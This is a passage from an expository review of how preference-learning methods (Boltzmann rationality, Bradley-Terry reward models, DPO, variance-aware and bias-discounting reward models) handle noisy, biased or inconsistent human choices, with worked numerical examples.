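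This is because a rational person may act the same way under different preferences. If she prefers tea to coffee, she always makes tea, whether it is better by 1 or by 10. A Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 1 makes tea 73% of the time in the first case and more than 99.99% in the second, so her mistakes reveal how strongly she prefers tea. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars however much she valued speed. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if she valued speed enough. After observing the far-sighted driver, the system typically had 25% confidence in the right reward function out of four, no better than a guess. Observing the most short-sighted driver raised this to 50%.

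These gains disappear if the system gets the bias wrong. When Chan and colleagues' system treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one case a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away, and the system infers that the larger reward isn't worth much more to her.

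Modelling the right type of bias was often enough, even when the system had its strength wrong. Modelling a person as short-sighted worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise, even when the system used the wrong kind of short-sightedness. This is much more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount rates, but Chan and colleagues' system had only 64 candidate reward functions, and pairs like the one in the café were not among them.

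Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task for a robot. But their study had no human participants, and they admit that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

### Fitting the rationality parameter

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann formula and measure β instead of assuming it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot. The system gave a simulated person four known reward functions to pursue, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that best fitted this feedback. It then used five more pieces of feedback to decide among 1,000 possible reward functions.

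For noisy people, the fitted β worked much better than the usual default of 1, and almost as well as the true value. Ghosal and colleagues report that it also helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulations and in a study with real participants. They also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low and less informative when it is high, so β affects which feedback is worth asking for.

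They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person never errs, her true reward function is among those that fit her choices best, whatever β the system assumes. If she errs, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With the person who picks the worse option 60 times in 100, an assumed β of 0.1 gives odds of only $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, for the wrong answer after 100 choices. But a low β does not correct the error, and after 1,000 choices the odds are back to 485 million to one.

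Fitting β would protect the value learner in that case. During calibration it would see her pick the option it knew to be worse more than half the time. The best-fitting β that is not negative would be zero, and the value learner would then ignore her choices and keep its prior. (Researchers have also tried adjusting β for bias when training language models, as the next section describes.)

In calibration, researchers assign people a goal, so they don't have to infer what people want. Shah and colleagues' known rewards serve the same purpose. The results apply to people's own goals only if people make the same mistakes when pursuing those. That seems doubtful for a bias such as temptation, because someone asked to pretend that she wants to avoid donuts isn't tempted by them.

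### Choosers who are still learning

All these systems assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed during observation. In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues dropped this assumption for people like the film viewer and proved how much an observer can infer under two models of learning.

The first requires only that the viewer's average regret, the enjoyment she misses per film by not choosing her best option, falls towards zero. An observer can then find her favourite by always assuming that her most recent choice is the best. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the observer's total regret exceeds the viewer's by at most 1.

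But the observer may learn nothing else. Suppose the chooser watches a thriller every night. She may dislike everything except thrillers, or she may enjoy all films equally, and she has no regret in either case. No method is guaranteed to tell these cases apart, so the observer would not know what to suggest if no thriller were available.

In the second model, she applies the Boltzmann formula to her current estimates, and the observer can recover all her preferences, up to a constant, by running the formula backwards on how often she has chosen each option:

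$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \text{the average of } \log p \text{ over all options}\right)$$

If she has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, and β is 1, the inferred rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early choices distort these figures, but the distortion shrinks as her record grows. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of films, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weakest when she hardly ever picks some genres.

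As in Chan and colleagues' simulations, the inference is possible only because her choices are noisy. A viewer who always chose her favourite would reveal nothing about the rest. The observer also has to know β. If the viewer decides after one bad film that she dislikes thrillers and never revises that opinion, the guarantee does not apply, and the observer would record her mistaken opinion as her taste.

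## Human preference data and the rationality language models assume

Like the observer of the film viewer, developers who train a chatbot on people's comparisons need to know β before they can learn anything about the annotators' preferences. They usually assume that β is 1 for every annotator in every comparison.

### The likelihood that trains a reward model

For a prompt $x$, let $y_w$ be the answer an annotator preferred and $y_l$ the one she rejected. If $r$ is the reward model and $\sigma(z)$ stands for $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives her choice the probability

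$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Developers look for the reward model that makes all $n$ recorded choices most probable, which means maximizing

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If many annotators compare the same two answers and 70% prefer the first, its best-fitting score is higher than the second's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The fit depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

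Using this likelihood means making three assumptions about people. The first is that all annotators share one reward scale, so the same probabilities apply whoever provides the label, as Liu and colleagues point out. The second is that the noise depends only on the difference in reward, so an even split always means that two answers are equally good, whether they are greetings or legal arguments. The third is that nobody errs systematically, so the better answer must win more than half of the votes.

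Some researchers relax the first assumption by estimating a separate β for each annotator. But the same person may judge recipes reliably and tax advice badly, and a single β can't represent both. In this model, annotators with different positive values of β also agree on which answer is better.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It rests on the same assumptions. In the longer method, developers train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ they started with. The best trade-off is

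$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Solving for $r$ gives τ times the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels in comparisons. The shortcut replaces $r$ with this expression in the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

The equation also shows why the cause of a split vote matters. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer the first. With a τ of 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time. With a τ of 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the first answer 98% of the time. This corrects the other 40% of votes if they were mistakes, but if 40% of users want the second answer, they will almost never get it.

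### When the model cannot see who is answering

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this likelihood produces when the data omit something that affects the choices. They call the missing information hidden context. It may be who the annotator is, which instructions she had, the day of the week, or error. They represent a noisy annotator's utility for each answer as a fixed number plus a hidden random draw, as in Thurstone's model, so mistakes and differences in taste enter their mathematics in the same way.

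The learned reward provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that annotators prefer an answer to the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. The proof assumes unlimited data and annotators who compare every pair of answers equally often.

The reason is fairly simple. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\hat{u}(a)$ the learned reward. At the best fit, no small change in $\hat{u}(a)$ improves the likelihood, which requires

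$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side is larger for answers with a higher learned reward, and the right side is larger for answers with a higher Borda count, so the two rankings agree. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

If every answer gets an independent error from the same distribution, the Borda count still ranks the answers by their fixed utilities, but differences between people can badly distort the ranking. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students prefer other content by 1 unit and 20% prefer the information about the grant by 20 units. Including the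 grant information is better by 3.2 units on average, but the learned reward puts the other content ahead by ln 4, or 1.39.

With three answers, the learned reward can disagree with the majority as well. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
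| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats every other option head-to-head, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select such an option. Without the comparisons with C, A's reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's.

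Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Using average utility would avoid the error about the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares, rather than to their comparisons, recovers the average. But this requires measuring those utilities in a common unit, which comparisons don't provide. The theorem also describes an idealized case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an enormous range of answers and changes as developers collect more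 data.

### Learning a spread as well as an average

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that something they can't see is affecting the comparisons.

They tested this on comparisons that annotators had made under two sets of instructions. Some annotators had to prefer helpful and honest answers, while others had to prefer answers that didn't go along with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without being given the instructions used for each comparison. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, work by setting these two goals against each other. When the researchers penalized answers with widely spread scores, the reward model preferred jailbroken answers much less often.

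Caution of this kind is harder to apply to the Pell Grant. If the other content is worth 0 to every student, the information about the grant is worth −1 to most students and 20 to low-income students. A developer who looks only at the low end of each distribution will leave the information out. But we could equally say that for low-income students the information is worth 0 and the other content −20, which doesn't change how any student compares the two. The other content then has the worse low end, so the developer will include the information.

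Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examined a common version of the idea, in which each answer's score follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that an annotator prefers the first of two answers is then

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

They proved that comparisons can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves $P$ unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, with means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the model predicts that 76% of annotators prefer the first answer. It predicts the same percentage with means of 20 and 10 and standard deviations of 10.

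Neither change alters which answer has the better mean or the better low end. A more serious problem arises when annotators compare only two answers to a prompt. The same 76% fits standard deviations of 1 for both answers, or of 1.41 for the first and 0 for the second. At the tenth percentile, the first answer is still ahead if the deviations are equal (0.72 against −0.28), but behind if they are 1.41 and 0 (0.19 against 1). We therefore can't tell from a single pair which of the two answers people disagree about.

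Fang and colleagues' remedy is to ask two further questions about each answer: whether it reaches a low standard of quality, $\tau_1$, and whether it reaches a higher one, $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points where $\Phi$ equals them, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

If the standards are set at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passed the first only 69% of the time, its mean would still be 1, but its standard deviation would be 2.

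In Fang and colleagues' experiments, these extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, one version of the method was 80.4% accurate, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model. On a second test, the same version scored 58.2% and the Bradley-Terry model 59.3%. The method did better in most other comparisons, but some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model's judgement, which would help even if the estimated spreads were wrong. If people provided the extra labels, they would also have to mean the same thing by "good enough".

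### Discounting comparisons that look biased

A spread of scores can represent disagreement, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators share. Horter and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes by giving each comparison its own β:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here $D$ is a language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that bias influenced the annotator's choice. β falls to one half when $D$ equals the threshold θ, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. The main experiment used a θ of 0.4 and a $k$ of 30. With these values, a comparison with a $D$ of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with a $D$ of 0.6 gets 0.002, so β is close to 0 or 1 unless $D$ is near θ.

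They used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the mistake in the Linda problem. BRU has 205 questions, and CogBias has about 30,000. They reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model.

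On CogBias, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 42.4% before training. Training with the same β for every comparison reduced it to about 1.8%, whether β was 1, 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. This is expected because the best fit puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3 divided by β, so changing β only rescales the error. Training with a separate β for each comparison raised accuracy to 67.6%. On BRU, accuracy after training was about 10% with a fixed β and 49.2% with a varying one, but the test had only 21 questions.

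The method works by discounting the biased labels until the correct ones outweigh them. Suppose $n_g$ annotators choose the correct answer, with a β of $\beta_g$, and $n_b$ choose the biased one, with a β of $\beta_b$. The correct answer gets the higher reward if

$$n_g\,\beta_g > n_b\,\beta_b$$

With three biased labels to each correct one, the judge has to set β for the biased labels to less than a third of its value for the correct ones for the correct answer to come out ahead. With β at 0.002 for the biased labels and 0.998 for the correct ones, the correct answer ends up about 5.6 ahead. But β never goes below zero, so lowering it can remove a comparison's influence but can't reverse the preference. If every annotator falls for the bias, $n_g$ is zero, and the judge can do no better than remove the question from the data.

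A β near zero also misdescribes the annotators, because it implies that they chose at random, when these simulated annotators chose the biased answer 75% of the time. Horter and colleagues' method treats bias as noise, which is safe only because the method then ignores whatever it has treated that way.

The judge supplies the normative assumption. For CogBias, the judge was another version of Mistral-7B, which picked the more biased of two answers. One answer in each pair was correct and the other biased, so this meant identifying the wrong answer. For some kinds of bias, the judge tended to pick the correct answer instead, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to decide when to reverse its choices. After that, it was right about 82% of the time. For the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 points higher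 than with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

So the method is useful because it can turn a model's ability to recognize a bias into an ability to avoid it. It is less clear what the human labels contribute when the judge model can already answer correctly. On questions without a correct answer, such as what a keyboard is worth, the judge would have to classify influences on a person's choice as legitimate or not. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally.

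### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some annotators may have no preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether a response expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on opinion survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion but wanted to be cooperative.

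Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers call the first case a non-attitude, because the content gives no basis for a preference. They call the second a constructed preference, because the annotator forms it on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. The annotator might see the neutral answer as balanced on one day and evasive on another.

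The study found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. It classed 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one case as a real but unsettled preference. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases and depend partly on the definitions. For example, an inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because it concerns a greeting. Ratings may also overstate how inconsistent people are when they compare answers, since someone who uses the scale differently from one day to the next could still choose consistently between two answers.

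A random utility model could describe the first annotator as someone whose taste in greetings changes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this kind of description for constructed preferences. If someone prefers an answer in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. They object that the model does not distinguish this person from one who has no preference, or from one whose answers depend on the wording of the question.

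In a second data set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

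Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency has a direction, so it won't average out. They may be right, but the scale could also produce part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators would partly mean removing those who find the requests less harmful. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

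Asking people twice or letting them abstain helps identify some of these cases, but not those where annotators consistently use different meanings of a word such as "helpful".

### Differences that annotators miss

Annotators can also have clear preferences but fail to see which answer satisfies them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle error may get half of the votes against a correct one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes would give the two answers about the same score, as it would if they were equally good.

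Xing's model borrows from Matějka and McKay's theory of rational inattention. The logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses the first answer is

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in reward that she would see after careful thought. In this model, β measures her attention and can differ from one comparison to the next, while η covers habits such as favouring the first or the longer answer.

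Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even if most annotators choose correctly in each pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators have no habits. B and C quote different figures for the same fact, which helps annotators notice that C is wrong, so 88% prefer B to C. A's advantages are harder to see, and only 60% prefer it to each of the others. On average, A is preferred 60% of the time and B 64%, so the Borda rule gives B the highest reward. Xing reached the same ranking by a different method and confirmed that it holds for percentages like these.

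More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Xing proved that any rewards and any levels of attention fit the data if the observer can choose the habits freely. Even if there are no habits and the observer knows β, low attention is expensive. To tell whether a difference in reward is +δ or −δ with at most a 5% chance of error, an observer needs at least

$$\frac{3.24}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

labels. For a δ of 1, that is 324 labels when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01. Giving annotators more time, better information or help from an AI system might therefore be worth more than hiring more of them.

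Xing also looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single reward for each model explained the votes, the log-odds would add up to zero around any circle of models. In the example with A, B and C, they add up to 2. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008).

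The excess of circles is real but small, so a single reward per model predicts the votes well. Xing acknowledges that limited attention need not be the cause, because pooling votes across many people and prompts can produce circles by itself.

### What language models assume about people

Language models increasingly judge people's choices, as in Horter and colleagues' method, so their own assumptions about human rationality matter too. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large collection of people's choices between gambles, and asked each model to predict what a person would choose. The table shows how the predictions correlated with people's actual choices, and with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, when the models reasoned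 step by step:

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

The models predicted that people would follow average payoffs much more closely than they do. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier and followed average payoffs less closely, and GPT-4-Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

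The test counts a choice as rational only if it has the highest average payoff. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, so the test counts her choice as irrational, but she may simply dislike risk, which is a preference. The results therefore show that the models predicted people badly, but not how much of the gap between predictions and choices comes from human error.

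A second experiment reversed the task. In 2017, Alan Jern and colleagues had shown people 47 choices between sets of candies and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, choosing that candy over a pair of others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice and infers preferences by Bayes' rule. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.95 with the model's and 0.97 with people's. When the options were electric shocks, both of GPT-4o's correlations fell, but its rankings stayed closer to people's (0.87) than to the rational model's (0.68).

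People therefore seem to interpret one another's choices with roughly the formula that AI researchers use, although they don't choose that way themselves. This may be one of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies people must have. It also means that a chatbot's users may not notice when it assumes they are more rational than they are. If someone keeps buying lottery tickets, a chatbot and a friend might both conclude that she enjoys them, when in fact she has misjudged the odds.

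The evidence for this is less direct than it could be, because Liu, Geng and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the choices in choices13k and so couldn't compare human and machine predictions about the same gambles. They cite an earlier study in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really were, which is consistent with this. They suggest training one model to meet people's expectations of good reasoning and another to simulate how people actually choose.

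### Fitting preferences and mistakes to a language model

Researchers can also ask what a language model itself prefers, given that it too may choose imperfectly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted preferences and decision-making imperfections together for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

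The models played three games with a scripted partner, in which they could contribute to a common fund, help to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a limited resource. The fitted utility function gives weights to the player's own money, the partner's money, inequality between them and the environment. The player chooses an action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\big[\omega\,p_1(a) + (1-\omega)\,p_T(a)\big]$$

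The player picks at random among the $N$ available actions with probability ε. Otherwise, it looks one step ahead with probability ω, which gives $p_1$, or plans to the end of the game with probability 1 − ω, which gives $p_T$. Both $p_1$ and $p_T$ use the Boltzmann formula, with an added tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action. The full planner may also discount later rounds. Because only the product of β and utility can be inferred from choices, the researchers fix the total size of the weights in advance.

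The researchers also gave the models 15 separate tests of preferences, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. In these tests, all three models gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight, and they usually gave the environment less weight than in the tests. Short-sighted planning doesn't explain the difference, because preferences fitted to the tests also underestimated how much money the player would get in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan. Preferences fitted to one game did help to predict choices in the others.

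Repeating a question is easier with a language model than with a person, because each game can start without any memory of earlier ones. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times, which helped them estimate β and ε. But a low contribution to the common fund can still mean that the player cares little about the partner, discounts later rounds or doesn't plan ahead. To choose among such explanations, the researchers start from prior probabilities that favour full planning and few random actions. Their method therefore tends to attribute choices to a preference when a mistake would explain them equally well.

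Models instructed to care only about the environment placed an estimated weight of 0.99 out of 1 on it in the game about preventing a loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a limited resource. They may have followed the instruction less faithfully in the second game, or they may have tried to follow it and misjudged which actions would preserve the resource.
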